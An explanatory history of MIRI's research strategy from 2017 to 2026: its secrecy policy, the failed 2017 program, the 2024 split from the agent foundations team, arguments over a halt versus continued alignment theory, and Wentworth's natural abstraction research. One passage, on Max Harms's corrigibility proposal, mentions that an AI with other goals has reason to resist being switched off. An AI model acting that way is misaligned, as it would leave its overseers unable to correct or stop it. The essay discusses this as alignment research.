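Soares also thought that secrecy would help people think. Researchers who expected to publish tended to avoid ideas that might be dangerous. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that the discussions would stay private. Writing for outsiders also took time, and Soares doubted that outsiders gained much from half-formed ideas. Most physicists never needed to read Michael Faraday's long notebooks on electricity and magnetism, because James Clerk Maxwell later condensed them into a few equations.

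Soares expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, get useful criticism from other scientists and raise money. It would also bear the social and practical burdens of keeping secrets, and researchers elsewhere would miss out on ideas they could have used. The last of these was the only one that didn't worry Soares much. On balance, Soares expected secrecy to speed up the research significantly.

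Abram Demski, who worked at MIRI under this policy, came to the opposite view. After leaving in 2024, Demski wrote that secret research lacks the feedback that public research gets and is probably much slower as a result, "contrary to some views at MIRI". Demski felt somewhat burned out on secret work and found it hard to see how it could do any good. People at MIRI had assumed that something would happen if they came up with something good enough, but it was never clear to Demski what.

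Soares and Demski both relied on their own experience, and no one can rerun those years with the research done openly. Demski's second complaint is harder to answer, because MIRI had planned to hold its ideas back until it had condensed them much further, and it gave up on the 2017 program without having published the technical work.

The policy also fits poorly with MIRI's leaders' later views on how soon advanced AI would arrive. Soares acknowledged in 2018 that the danger of helping other developers mattered less if advanced AI was close, because new ideas would have little time to spread. MIRI adopted secrecy partly because it wasn't willing to bet on advanced AI being close. Its leaders later gave up on both programs largely because they thought there was too little time. If they were right, MIRI had accepted the drawbacks of secrecy to guard against a danger that mattered mostly if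 advanced AI was further away.

The harm to fundraising took longer to appear. In 2020, Open Philanthropy alone gave MIRI \$4.38 million. But when MIRI asked the public for money in 2025, a reader of the Effective Altruism Forum, a site about doing good as effectively as possible, asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and budgets over several years. Sabien, a MIRI employee, replied that the reader was overestimating the role of secrecy, and that MIRI mainly wanted donors who would fund a range of long shots without asking for a full justification of each.

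The policy also covered agent foundations. MIRI (2020) wrote that it kept most of its research outside the 2017 program private, and that the published part was not representative. Judging the agent foundations team by its papers from these years therefore leaves out some of its work.

### "Largely failed"

In December 2019 MIRI reported "steady progress" on the 2017 program but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, Soares wrote that the project, an attempt to find practical foundations for an alignable AI without relying on gradient descent, had "largely failed". He meant that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

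Soares didn't know whether to blame MIRI's execution of the work, the difficulty of the subject, or the theory behind it. If MIRI had made mistakes, a better team could succeed, and if the subject was too hard, more time might help, but if the theory was wrong, nobody should try it again. Many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory. Some staff stayed on to try to rescue the work, while others moved to different experiments or left.

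Outsiders could not help find the cause because they had never seen the technical details. In 2018, Soares had not listed this among the disadvantages of secrecy. Other researchers can at least learn what not to try when a public project fails.

Soares also thought the work was going too slowly for the time available, given how hard alignment seemed. MIRI wanted projects with a real chance of getting the first AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work) built on foundations that make alignment possible. This is a much harder test than deconfusion, which requires only that people think more clearly as a result. The 2017 program could have failed it even if its researchers learned something, and logical induction would fail it too.

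One LessWrong user took the announcement to mean that MIRI was giving up its approach to agent foundations. A MIRI employee replied that the organization was scaling back the 2017 program, "not scaling back work on the set of projects linked to agent foundations". The user explained that they had meant "agent foundations" in its broad sense.

The reply clarifies what had "largely failed", but it was a poor predictor of what happened next. In a later account of its finances and plans, MIRI (2024) said it began cutting its alignment research as a whole in late 2020 and 2021. Bourgon described MIRI's support in 2021 and 2022 for both agent foundations and the 2017 program as "smaller-scale".

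### From regrouping to policy, 2021 to early 2024

After the 2020 verdict, MIRI considered becoming a home for many approaches to alignment, or committing to a single new one if it found one with a real chance of working. It spent 2021 and 2022 looking, and held long discussions with other researchers about the risks of AI. Its yearly spending fell from \$7.7 million in 2020 to \$5.4 million in 2022.

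MIRI did try some new ideas. In November 2021 it offered more than \$1 million for help building a new kind of training data, meant to teach AI models to show more of their inner workings. MIRI thought this Visible Thoughts Project was a long shot but more promising than most ideas. Harlan (2024) reported in *MIRI's May 2024 Newsletter* that MIRI had eventually shut the project down.

None of this gave MIRI a new main research program. In late 2021 Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim" and saw no way out "through hard work alone".

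Two things changed MIRI's plans in 2023. The first was that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, were more capable than some people at MIRI had expected. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Bourgon reported a poll of most of MIRI's researchers from that fall. Their median estimate was that AGI would arrive in nine years, or about 2032. The mean was 14.6 years, but it included one estimate of 52 years.

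The second was that the public and policymakers took warnings about human extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. An article in which Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs was the most-read page on *Time* magazine's website for a week. Bourgon attended a US Senate forum that the majority leader opened by asking everyone present for their probability of a doomsday caused by AI.

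MIRI's leaders therefore had less hope that anyone would solve alignment in time and more hope, though still not much, that governments would stop the race. Bourgon wrote that efforts to change policy were very unlikely to save the world, but that every other plan MIRI knew of was even less likely to.

The new strategy combined policy, communications and research. Through policy, MIRI would seek an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than people, and communications would help bring that about. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) described the goal as getting the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. Research would probably rank below the other two, but Bourgon wrote that MIRI's alignment research programs would continue. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) repeated that MIRI was still supporting "various technical research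 programs". Two months later, MIRI announced its parting with the agent foundations team.

The notes to the January update may help to explain this. According to them, Soares and Yudkowsky thought that people should not attempt technical alignment at all with their current abilities. They preferred to make humans more intelligent first, for example by "uploading" (running a person's mind on a computer), and let those smarter people solve the problem. Someone who believes this can want a very long halt and still not expect much from the theorists of 2024.

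MIRI also printed a dissent in the notes, written by a member of the organization. The dissenter accepted the short-term push on policy and communications but thought research was what MIRI did best in the longer term. They wanted MIRI to keep a substantial focus on research and hire more people for experimental work. In their view, government advisers and decision-makers at AI companies lacked strong technical arguments for taking the risk seriously, and perhaps only MIRI could supply some of them. They expected little from regulation within three years.

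However, the dissenter was arguing for a change of direction, not defending agent foundations as it stood. They wanted MIRI to use its experience in the field to produce theory that would help regulators, for example by working out how to measure whether an AI system meets a safety standard.

### The announcement of June 2024

MIRI announced in its June newsletter that the agent foundations team, "including Scott Garrabrant and others", would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team and championed it within the organization. As AI capabilities advanced, they had grown more doubtful that such work would produce "significant results within the relevant timeframes", and had turned to other priorities.

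The June 2024 judgment is narrower than the one from 2020, when Soares thought the theory behind the 2017 program might be wrong. In 2024, MIRI reported no error in the theory of agent foundations and no failure by the team. It called some of the team's work "stellar" and thanked the members for a real attempt at one of the most important problems people face.

In the announcement, MIRI didn't explain what would count as a significant result or how long the "relevant timeframes" were. The poll of its researchers gives some idea of the timeframes, but Soares and Yudkowsky made the judgment, and MIRI did not publish their individual answers. The reasoning about time is open to dispute, but an error in it would not show that the research was close to succeeding.

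MIRI's leaders had considered keeping the team, either by giving it a new focus, perhaps of the sort the dissenter had wanted, or by letting it become an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship. A fiscal sponsor is a nonprofit that takes in donations for a group and handles its legal and financial administration, while the group runs its own work. MIRI already did this for AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI. The arrangement need not have cost MIRI much, because donors would have given money specifically for the team. MIRI decided that parting ways "made the most sense" and didn't explain why it had turned down the alternatives.

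A LessWrong commenter found this puzzling. They wrote that the point of a halt is to use the extra time for something, and asked why MIRI wouldn't at least sponsor research on the problems it wants people to solve. Rob Bensinger of MIRI's communications staff replied that the leadership wasn't hopeful enough to keep supporting the work. Bensinger's remark that the work was "net-positive" was a personal opinion.

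Bensinger added that MIRI was open to projects inside and outside alignment, including some that would be useful only if there was a halt. So MIRI had not ruled out slow research in principle, but its leaders didn't expect enough from agent foundations.

Lack of money doesn't seem to have forced the decision. MIRI expected to end 2024 with \$16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years. It did have some reason to be careful, because it didn't know whether donors who had paid for alignment research would also pay for policy work.

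Demski described the same event more bluntly, writing that MIRI had "eliminated" the team as part of its change of strategy. The process that led to the decision had taken up much of Demski's research time in the first half of 2024, so it was under way early in the year, around when MIRI was telling the public that its alignment research would continue. MIRI may not have decided by then, but supporters of the research had little warning. Several people inside and outside MIRI told Demski to continue much the same work, and Demski decided to do so, focusing mainly on the tiling problem.

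### How an employee saw it later

In 2025 Sabien called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time", writing that it had done a lot of good research and that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency in the wider field of AI. Sabien described "the research push of 2020/2021" as a large, speculative project that had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. Sabien did not say whether this push was the last phase of the 2017 program or something MIRI tried while it was regrouping.

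Sabien said this was one employee's opinion and that Soares, Yudkowsky or Bourgon might disagree. Sabien was writing during a fundraiser, in reply to a reader who asked which of MIRI's projects had succeeded, and so had a reason to present the team's record well. But Sabien admitted in the same reply that a large project had come to nothing, which makes the praise more credible. The praise is also compatible with the 2024 decision, because a team can do good work that its employer no longer expects to matter in time.

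Sabien thought that small, clear projects at MIRI succeeded more often than large or vague ones, and that projects rarely had a chance without an owner who had a clear and ambitious vision. The second lesson may apply to the agent foundations team, because Soares and Yudkowsky, the two people who had championed its work within MIRI, stopped doing so once they lost hope in it.

### What MIRI kept

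MIRI still does some alignment research. When Roko (2024) asked on the Effective Altruism Forum what the organization was doing, a member of its communications team listed some alignment research, "though much less than before". A former communications manager wrote in 2026 that MIRI had never stopped, because the world will eventually need a technical solution unless it wants to halt AI forever. The former manager declined to answer when asked how many people were working on it.

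MIRI's staff pages show roughly how its research staff changed. *Our Team*, an older list from Bourgon's time as chief executive, includes Garrabrant, Demski, Fallenstein, Sam Eisenstat and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen among the research staff. Of those five, only Fallenstein and Eisenstat were still on MIRI's *Team* page by the spring of 2026. Two others, Max Harms and Brian Abeyta, were listed as researchers. That makes four researchers on a staff of 26, not counting those who work on governance.

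At least one of the four seems to have stayed close to agent foundations. *Sam Eisenstat*, a MIRI staff profile, describes Eisenstat as working on logical uncertainty and exploring its parallels with ordinary reasoning about probability. MIRI may not have updated this description, since the older list contains the same sentences. Fallenstein, who had helped start the 2017 program, works on "basic theoretical questions" in alignment, according to MIRI's *Benya Fallenstein*.

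Harms works on corrigibility, which was part of the 2014 agenda and an area where MIRI had given itself low marks. In a 2025 interview with Wilbin, Harms proposed making corrigibility an AI system's only goal. A system with other goals has a reason to resist being switched off, since it can't reach those goals once it is off. Harms argued that without other goals this conflict might disappear, and that an AI that was broadly obedient to people might turn out to be aligned as well. Harms had worked out a theoretical framework, but almost nobody had tested it by training an AI system, and Harms was looking for collaborators who would.

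MIRI also has a separate Technical Governance Team, which does technical research to support its policy work. One of its researchers, Aaron Scher, studies how countries could check that others are keeping to an international agreement on AI. Four people on the 2026 staff list have the title of technical governance researcher, the same number as work in the rest of MIRI's research.

MIRI could now afford more research of either kind. In early 2026, it received \$10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and \$2.9 million from an anonymous donor, according to its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Together with the \$3.4 million from its fundraiser, these gifts roughly tripled its reserves. If its alignment research stays small, it will be because its leaders still expect more from other work.

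## The argument from the deadline and the first replies to it, 2024

MIRI's leaders gave up on agent foundations because they expected the theory to come too late. They never set the argument out in full, but from what MIRI published in 2024 it goes roughly like this:

1. A theory good enough to help align a superintelligent system is many years away.
2. AI that could cause a catastrophe may be only a few years away.
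3. Unless somebody delays that AI, the theory will therefore probably come too late.
4. Governments might agree to a delay, and by 2024 this seemed a little less unlikely than before.
5. So effort should go into buying time.

The argument doesn't depend on the quality of the research, since even brilliant work fails the test if it needs 30 years. It also holds only if nobody delays AI. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Bourgon wrote that MIRI had grown more pessimistic about alignment research succeeding in time if policy failed to give the field longer. Harlan Stewart, of MIRI's communications team, described the hope as a stop lasting "a very long time", long enough for the world to find some realistic way forward. Step 3 no longer applies under such a stop, and several of the first replies started from this point.

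### How long MIRI thought it had

The best figures for step 2 come from MIRI's fall 2023 poll of its researchers, which used a definition of AGI from the forecasting site Metaculus. The median answer was nine years until AGI. Most answers were under ten years, but one answer of 52 pulled the mean up to 14.6. Bourgon stressed how uncertain this was, but thought that AGI might well be only a few years away and no longer seemed likely to be 30 or more.

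In 2016 and 2017, according to Bensinger, various people at MIRI had moved their median estimates to between 2030 and 2040, and the estimates had shifted only a little since. The poll's median, about 2032, is inside that range, so the poll doesn't show sudden alarm at MIRI. The expected date had hardly moved, but six or seven of the years before it had passed. Soares and Yudkowsky gave the rapid progress of AI as their reason for losing hope. Perhaps they had shortened their own forecasts more than their colleagues had, or had expected the theory to be further along by then.

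### An illustration

A small calculation shows how the argument works. Suppose the chance that AGI has not yet arrived halves every nine years, which means a chance of about 7% in any given year. Suppose also that the theory needs $T$ years of work, and that a halt of $H$ years, shorter than $T$, begins at once. The chance that the theory is finished before AGI arrives is then

$$P = 2^{-(T-H)/9}$$

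A theory that needs 20 years has a probability of about 0.21 of being finished before AGI arrives. A 15-year halt would leave only five of those years in which AGI could arrive, raising the probability to about 0.68. The nine years come from the poll, but the 20 and the 15 are made up, so this is an illustration, not a forecast.

| Years the theory needs | Chance it is finished first, no halt | With a 15-year halt |
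|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| 30 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The result depends most on how long the theory takes to develop, which nobody knows. MIRI's leaders didn't publish an estimate for agent foundations. A theory that takes ten years would have had nearly an even chance of being finished in time without a halt, while one that takes 50 years would probably come too late even with a halt.

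The calculation also treats the 20 years as certain. If the theory is equally likely to need five years or 35, the average is still 20, but the chance of finishing first without a halt rises from 0.21 to 0.37, because nearly all of that chance comes from the lucky five-year case. One LessWrong commenter on Bourgon's update in effect argued for the lucky case, saying that people might solve technical alignment, or at least become much less confused about it, within ten years. The commenter estimated that only about 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach, and said that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. Late nineteenth-century physicists spent decades looking for the ether because they all took absolute rest for granted, and progress came quickly once Einstein dropped that assumption. To outsiders, the commenter wrote, such progress looks like somebody doing something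 odd in a corner until it suddenly makes sense.

Einstein, Newton and Darwin make breakthroughs look more likely than they are, because people remember the solved problems and not the ones that are still open. All three also had a great deal of other people's data to work from. But the commenter's case needs only a modest chance of a breakthrough, which is enough to make the deadline argument weaker than it looks when everyone uses a single estimate.

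The calculation overstates the benefit of a halt because it assumes that the halt is certain and starts immediately. If the halt has only a 10% chance of happening, it raises the theory's chances from 0.21 to 0.26, and cutting the time needed to develop the theory from 20 years to about 17.5 would do as much. An organization choosing between the two would have to ask which its money could more easily bring about, and MIRI thought a successful halt very unlikely. The calculation also assumes that AI makes no progress during the halt. Bensinger expected better algorithms to keep lowering the computing power needed for a dangerous system, so that any legal limit would have to fall over time. If AI kept advancing at half speed during the halt, the theory's chances would drop from 0.68 to 0.38.

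The table assumes a constant yearly risk, which leaves some chance that AGI takes a very long time. If AGI were instead certain to arrive after five to 13 years of unhindered work, a theory that takes 20 years to develop would have no chance of finishing first without a halt and would be sure to do so with one. People who are confident about the date should therefore care even more about a halt than the table suggests.

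Finally, the argument holds only if theorists keep working at the same pace. AI systems that prove theorems have since made that look doubtful, but in 2024 the more immediate question was who, if anyone, would do the work.

### Who would use the extra time

The formula can also be written as $2^{H/9} \times 2^{-T/9}$. If the theory needs more than 15 years, a 15-year halt multiplies its chance by about 3.2, whatever the initial chance. If nobody is working on the theory, its chance is zero with or without the halt.

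A commenter under MIRI's June 2024 announcement made a similar argument. They wrote that the aim should be to maximize "the product of timeline delay and rate of alignment insights", and that there was little point in delaying AI by a year if nobody did useful alignment research in that year. The claim about delay goes a bit too far, because if AI is likely to kill everyone, an extra year is worth having for its own sake, and people could spend it on other kinds of alignment research or on better institutions. But it is a fair objection to anyone who wants a halt in order to solve alignment.

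MIRI's stated policy goal was a halt that would last until humanity's understanding of the relevant phenomena had "drastically changed", which would require further research. Bensinger thought a well-designed halt might gain "quite a few decades", but he didn't regard it as a permanent solution. He wanted people to work on human enhancement and "plausibly" on alignment during the halt.

If a halt can last for decades, the deadline is no reason to drop a theory that needs 20 years to develop. MIRI's leaders needed a further reason, and Bensinger gave one when he said they had too little hope in agent foundations itself. That may have been a sound judgment of the research.

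They could have answered that the theorists should wait, since there was no halt yet and somebody could restart the work if one came. But a research group is hard to reassemble. Its members take other jobs, and much of what they know is only in their heads, especially at an organization that had kept most of its research private. A halt might also be short or fragile, and much of it could be over before a field that needed five years to rebuild was ready. Keeping a handful of people at work would guard against that for little money, although someone other than MIRI could fund them.

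### Being ready for AI that can help

The supporter who drafted an open letter against the split had a different reason for wanting the research to continue. The supporter thought there might be a period in which AI systems were good enough to speed up alignment research but not yet dangerous, and wanted the theory to be ready to benefit from it. On this view, the theorists of 2024 only had to get the problems into a state in which people or AI systems could finish them quickly.

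Bensinger doubted that there would be a period when AI systems were limited enough to be honest and safe, yet clever enough to be a great help with alignment. Discussing a proposal by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, Bensinger argued that this target is narrow and may not exist. People would also have to check the systems' answers, perhaps within weeks or months. Checking an answer is sometimes easier than finding it, but Bensinger thought answers about alignment were especially hard to check.

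If Bensinger is right about checking, the supporter's case gets stronger in one respect. A proof that an agent is safe depends on its definition of "safe", and verifying the proof by machine won't reveal that the definition is wrong. The people best placed to notice are those who have spent years watching plausible definitions fail, and others can't gain that experience in a few weeks. But their experience doesn't help if the AI systems are already dangerous by the time they are useful.

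### A separate home, and separate donors

The same supporter came to favor the split because an independent group could raise its own money, control its own budget and choose its own agenda. For several weeks the supporter had been helping the researchers look for a fiscal sponsor and advising them on how to form an organization. The researchers had not yet agreed on a leader or an agenda. Another commenter thought they shouldn't try to agree on an agenda yet and should start with an umbrella organization for individual researchers.

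A third commenter liked the split for reasons of reputation. Advocacy and theoretical research are very different activities, and with the two separated, MIRI could take more controversial positions and the theorists could get money from people who disliked MIRI's politics. The concern was reasonable. A funder who opposes a halt may not want to pay for an organization that campaigns for one, and it is awkward for a group to tell governments that nobody will solve alignment in time while asking donors to fund its attempt. Another commenter wondered whether an organization calling for a worldwide ban on machine intelligence research should still be named the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

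These were good reasons for the team to work elsewhere, but in June 2024 it had nowhere else to go. Demski wrote that August, in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, of having spent more than a month without a job or a grant and having opened a page on Patreon, where fans support artists and writers with small monthly payments. A reader pointed out that making up a salary would take hundreds of supporters at the highest level on offer. Demski said that money from people who already valued the work would be much nicer than having to justify the work regularly in grant applications.

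Grant applications were a problem for others besides Demski. *AFFINE*, a retrospective on the group that supporters set up, explains that funding and reputation go to work whose value is easy to see, and that most training programs want results within months. In an unsettled field, the only reliable way to get results that fast is to accept someone's framework too early and fill in the details. That suits agent foundations badly, because much of its work is finding out which framework is wrong.

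Even a willing funder may not know what to fund. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, a grantmaker wrote that people in their position were well placed to back speculative basic research, but that they didn't know how to evaluate it and preferred to defer to experts. They therefore gave money to PIBBSS, which supports unusual approaches to AI safety, though they worried that it was moving toward more mainstream work. MIRI had been one of the few places with both the money and the expertise. The supporters were probably right that the team would be better off in an organization that believed in it, but they were too optimistic about how soon it would have one.

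### Whether people should attempt alignment at all

Soares and Yudkowsky think people should become more intelligent before they attempt alignment, a view that is easily confused with the deadline argument. In a remark that Wei Dai quoted under Bourgon's update, Yudkowsky said he no longer believed that present civilization would solve alignment even "with 30-50 years of hard work", partly because he thought universities and other institutions can't tell real alignment work from bogus work.

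Yudkowsky's claim is much stronger than the deadline argument, under which a theory that takes 30 years to develop is worth pursuing if AI development halts for 30 years. If Yudkowsky is right, today's theorists would waste such a halt.

It isn't clear that Soares agreed about the reason. A reply to Dai quoted an earlier essay in which Soares called it "flatly false" that the problem is extraordinarily hard on a technical level. Soares thought it looked like a normal problem of mastering a scientific field, except that people would have to master it before spending much time with the thing they were studying. Soares was less hopeful because nobody seemed to be working on the hard parts. Someone who believes that has a reason to recruit more people to work on those parts, and at least some reason to keep a team that MIRI had formed to do so.

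Vanessa Kosoy, whose learning-theoretic agenda is a rival attempt at a theory, gives three objections to enhancement in *AI Alignment Metastrategy*.

- Making adults substantially more intelligent may be harder than alignment itself. Kosoy has a plan for alignment and isn't sure that anyone has a serious one for enhancement. Selecting embryos seems more feasible but would take too long.
- Enhancement may not be safe. The human brain is like a huge program that nobody documented, and changes that raise intelligence could also alter a person's values. The enhanced people would have reasons to hide this.
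- The necessary experiments on people are probably illegal in most countries, and changing the law would take time that may not be available.

Kosoy also wants to stop AI development as far as possible, but would use the time for theory. Researchers would develop the mathematics until they could propose alignment methods with high confidence. They would test the mathematics in ways that do little harm if it is wrong, and return to it whenever a test failed. Kosoy has a stake in the theoretical work, but doesn't reject enhancement outright. Enhancement doesn't make AI more powerful, so people could pursue both.

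One commenter on Bourgon's update thought gene editing hopeless because thousands of genes affect intelligence, each slightly. Another answered that this only means making more edits, and that the variants already known could raise an embryo's IQ by about 30 points. Even if that is true, a child born in 2024 would not start doing research until the mid-2040s. In the illustration above, the chance that AGI has not arrived after 20 years is 0.21. Enhancement by this route therefore depends on a halt at least as much as the theory does, so the deadline can't be a reason to prefer it.

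Uploading, the example in Bourgon's update, might be quicker if anyone knew how to do it, but it has its own dangers. Whoever owns the computer would have absolute power over the person running on it. One commenter also argued that an upload that ran much faster than a human and received many improvements would be a kind of superintelligence, and a hazardous one. Another commenter suggested training alignment researchers for five or six years, as long as people routinely spend on two university degrees, and said nobody had tried a program of that length.

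Even successful enhancement would not make present work useless. One commenter accepted the whole plan, including the genetically enhanced "superbabies", but still thought that people should give them as much earlier work as possible. Anyone who rejects this would have to think that today's theory is too poor even to be a useful starting point, but MIRI had called some of it "stellar".

### How much MIRI's loss of hope counts

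Nobody had worked on the theory longer than MIRI, so its leaders' loss of hope is evidence even for people who find their arguments incomplete. The leaders had also championed the team themselves, and giving up on one's own project is usually painful, so their judgment is more credible than one that suited them would be.

The deadline argument is more credible at some steps than at others. Soares and Yudkowsky had information that outsiders lacked about the prospects of MIRI's own theory, because they could see the unpublished work, but they had no such advantage in predicting the date of AGI. Bensinger, defending MIRI's record, argued that it is easier to predict where AI will end up than how it will get there, just as people could use physics to predict that a probe would one day reach the Moon but not when. The deadline argument depends on a prediction of when. It also depends on the chance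 of an international halt, and MIRI was new to that question.

MIRI's yearly predictions from 2015 to 2017 show a mixed record at forecasting its own research. In a 2025 comment on a fundraiser by MIRI (2025), Sabien wrote, without giving figures, that people at MIRI seem to be "pretty calibrated" when they give a project some percentage chance of working out.

Dai thought MIRI's leaders were habitually overconfident. Dai had recommended enhancing human intelligence since at least 2011, when MIRI still thought it could solve both AI and alignment quickly. Now Dai suspected MIRI of being too sure in the opposite direction. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), Dai wrote that MIRI had abandoned its early plan to build a safe AI itself mainly because of new evidence about how technically difficult alignment was. Dai argued that there were good enough reasons to reject the plan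 even without that evidence, for instance that a small team was unlikely to find every hidden safety problem in time. This history suggests discounting the leaders' confidence in 2024, but it doesn't show that they were wrong then, since they may have learned from having been badly wrong before.

Dai still supported a pause but put the chance of disaster from failed alignment at only about 50%, which shows that one can want a halt without sharing the MIRI leaders' despair about research. Others outside MIRI shared some of that despair. *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024), written by a donor, described a "disturbingly high probability" that alignment research would not succeed before superintelligence arrived, and favored policy work. This gives some support to the deadline argument, though the donor was writing about alignment research in general and had no special knowledge of agent foundations.

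Some people drew a broader conclusion from MIRI's decision than MIRI did. One LessWrong commenter wrote that MIRI had stopped funding safety research altogether, and that its experience and record should also count in any discussion of other approaches. The claim about funding was wrong, since MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and Bensinger expected it to sponsor more.

Another commenter answered the second part. They agreed with Soares and Yudkowsky that the work MIRI had been funding probably wouldn't yield many useful results, but saw no reason to think the same of all agent foundations research. They had hopes for natural abstractions and for singular learning theory, which studies mathematically how neural networks learn. They also mentioned computational mechanics, which studies what a system must keep track of to predict a process as well as possible, and the study of agents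 with incomplete preferences, which don't rank every pair of options. As far as the commenter knew, Soares and Yudkowsky had paid attention only to natural abstractions among these. *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations* likewise defined the field as broader than "old-school MIRI-type" work.

The deadline also applies to these approaches if they need as many years. But the leaders' private knowledge of MIRI's research is weak evidence about the work other people were doing with different mathematics, which has to be judged by its results.

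## Natural abstractions, 2021 to 2026

Years before MIRI parted with its agent foundations team, Soares worked there on the idea that even a superintelligence would share many of our concepts, because the structure of the world makes some concepts useful to any mind. His attempt didn't succeed. John Wentworth, working outside MIRI, announced a research project on much the same idea in 2021 and has continued it since, working with David Lorell in recent years. Their results show what five more years of work could add to an idea that people at MIRI once had hopes for.

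### The hypothesis and the plan

An abstraction is a summary that leaves out most of the detail. A computer contains a huge number of moving electrons, but an engineer can predict what it will do from the voltages at certain points, and a programmer can ignore even the voltages. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that good summaries depend mostly on the world, so many different minds end up with roughly the same ones. A mouse running from a cat has to track where the cat is and which way it is heading, but the movement of each hair has no effect the mouse could predict. Nearly any other animal in the mouse's place would need the same summary.

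The way babies learn words is some evidence for this view. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) note in *Natural Latents* that babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples. A few examples can't single out one meaning among all the possible ones, so babies must already divide the world into likely meanings, apparently in much the same way as the adults around them.

The hypothesis matters for alignment because people's goals are about things like trees and families, which don't appear in the equations of physics. Someone who plants a tree wants the tree itself to be healthy, not just to believe that it is. To give an AI system that goal, its makers have to find whatever in the system's model of the world corresponds to the tree.

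Wentworth explained his plan most fully in *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023). Researchers would first understand abstraction well enough to recognize a concept inside a neural network. They would then read through an AI's concepts and choose one that would make a good goal. Finally, if the AI has a general-purpose procedure for finding plans, they would "retarget the search" by pointing that procedure at the chosen concept. Wentworth isn't committed to the last step. He works on abstraction because a poor understanding of it seems to block many different plans.

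Researchers who study the insides of neural networks usually begin by picking a unit to look at, such as a single neuron, and then find that it responds to several unrelated things. Wentworth attributes this to picking the wrong units, whereas many researchers conclude that networks are hopelessly complicated. In his view, the network determines what the right units are, and researchers need a theory to identify them.

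He wants definitions that still work when someone is trying to get around them, and his model is information theory. Suppose an engineer wants to stop a device from leaking information by radio. If the engineer only makes sure that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the signals inside the device, an eavesdropper might still recover the secret with more complicated statistics. No method can recover it if the two have zero mutual information, which is Shannon's measure of how much one thing reveals about another.

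Wentworth had earlier tried to find an agent's goals more directly. He took equations that biologists use to describe how *E. coli* bacteria steer toward food and looked for a simple probabilistic model hidden in them. The results were extremely unstable because too many models fitted the equations. He concluded that the definition of an agent was missing something, possibly the requirement that the variables in an agent's model match things in its surroundings. By the time of the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), he was planning to understand agency through abstraction.

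### A gas in a box

The clearest example is a gas in a closed box, where each collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about how they are moving. If each collision doubles the uncertainty, an observer who starts with measurements accurate to one part in a quadrillion will know nothing useful about a molecule's velocity after about 50 collisions, which take far less than a millionth of a second in ordinary air. Measurements a billion times better would delay this by only 30 more collisions.

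Chaos erases much of the information about a gas in a box, but collisions leave the total energy and number of molecules unchanged, and the volume stays fixed. After a short time, only these three numbers can help predict the gas's behavior. A human, an alien and a superintelligence would all have to rely on them, however differently their minds worked.

Soares described the same case as a sharp divide between superintelligence and omniscience. As people learn physics, their predictions about the gas improve until they reach the one based on energy. After that, no amount of extra intelligence helps until they can simulate every molecule exactly. He and Wentworth both hoped that concepts like "tree" and "window" would turn out to be a little like energy. But windows aren't conserved as energy is, so the theory needs a weaker requirement than conservation that still picks out particular concepts.

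### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth's Telephone Theorem, an early result, generalizes the gas example. In the children's game of telephone, each player whispers a message to the next. Let $X_0$ be the original message and $X_t$ what player $t$ hears, where each message depends only on the one before. Write $I(X_0;X_t)$ for the mutual information between $X_0$ and $X_t$.

1. No player can know more about the original than the previous player did, so $I(X_0;X_t)$ never rises along the chain.
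2. It can't fall below zero either, so it has to level off.
3. Once it has nearly leveled off, each player passes on almost everything they have. The best guess about the original, $P(X_0\mid X_t)$, then stays almost the same from one player to the next.

Information therefore travels a long way only if the chain nearly conserves it. If the "players" are snapshots of the gas at successive times, information about its energy survives, but the details of the collisions are lost.

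The theorem has a short proof and a broad scope, but it doesn't establish much about ordinary concepts. It applies in the limit of infinite distance, and it leaves open whether the surviving information fits into a small summary. In a long 2023 critique of the research, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner gave the example of a spinning gear. Someone a few feet away can see how fast it turns, but someone in another galaxy can't, so information about the gear's speed is lost at that distance. Most concepts people care about are useful only at some distances.

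### The reviews of 2023

Soares studied Wentworth's work in 2022, partly by questioning him throughout a trip of about 36 hours. In his review, Soares liked the aim and many of the intuitions but found the technical ideas "oversold and underwhelming".

One of his examples was a claim that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents, because a market can turn down a guaranteed gain. Suppose a market of two people is offered a deal in which Alice loses \$1 and Bob gains \$3, and Alice refuses. They are then offered the reverse, and Bob refuses. If they had accepted both deals, each would have gained \$2. Soares replied that two capable traders would accept both deals or settle up privately, and Wentworth seemed to change his mind.

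Soares had a more serious objection to a theorem about information that many parts of a system share. The theorem worked only for infinitely many variables, and he could find no version that behaved well for a finite number. He needed a finite version because he was trying to learn something about windows, which are finite in number. Wentworth had also extended a classical theorem in statistics under which, roughly, data that has a small summary must follow one of a family of simple distributions. Soares answered that this theorem assumed a small summary existed, when the whole question was why such summaries exist. Wentworth agreed that this was a "great big gap".

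Chan, Lang and Jenner wrote out formal proofs of the Telephone Theorem and the statistical theorem. They rejected Wentworth's estimate that the core theory was 80% complete, because the theory did not explain how minds represent abstractions and its theorems were about infinite limits. They also pointed out that Wentworth had started the theory to test the natural abstraction hypothesis by experiment, but after almost two years there had been no major test.

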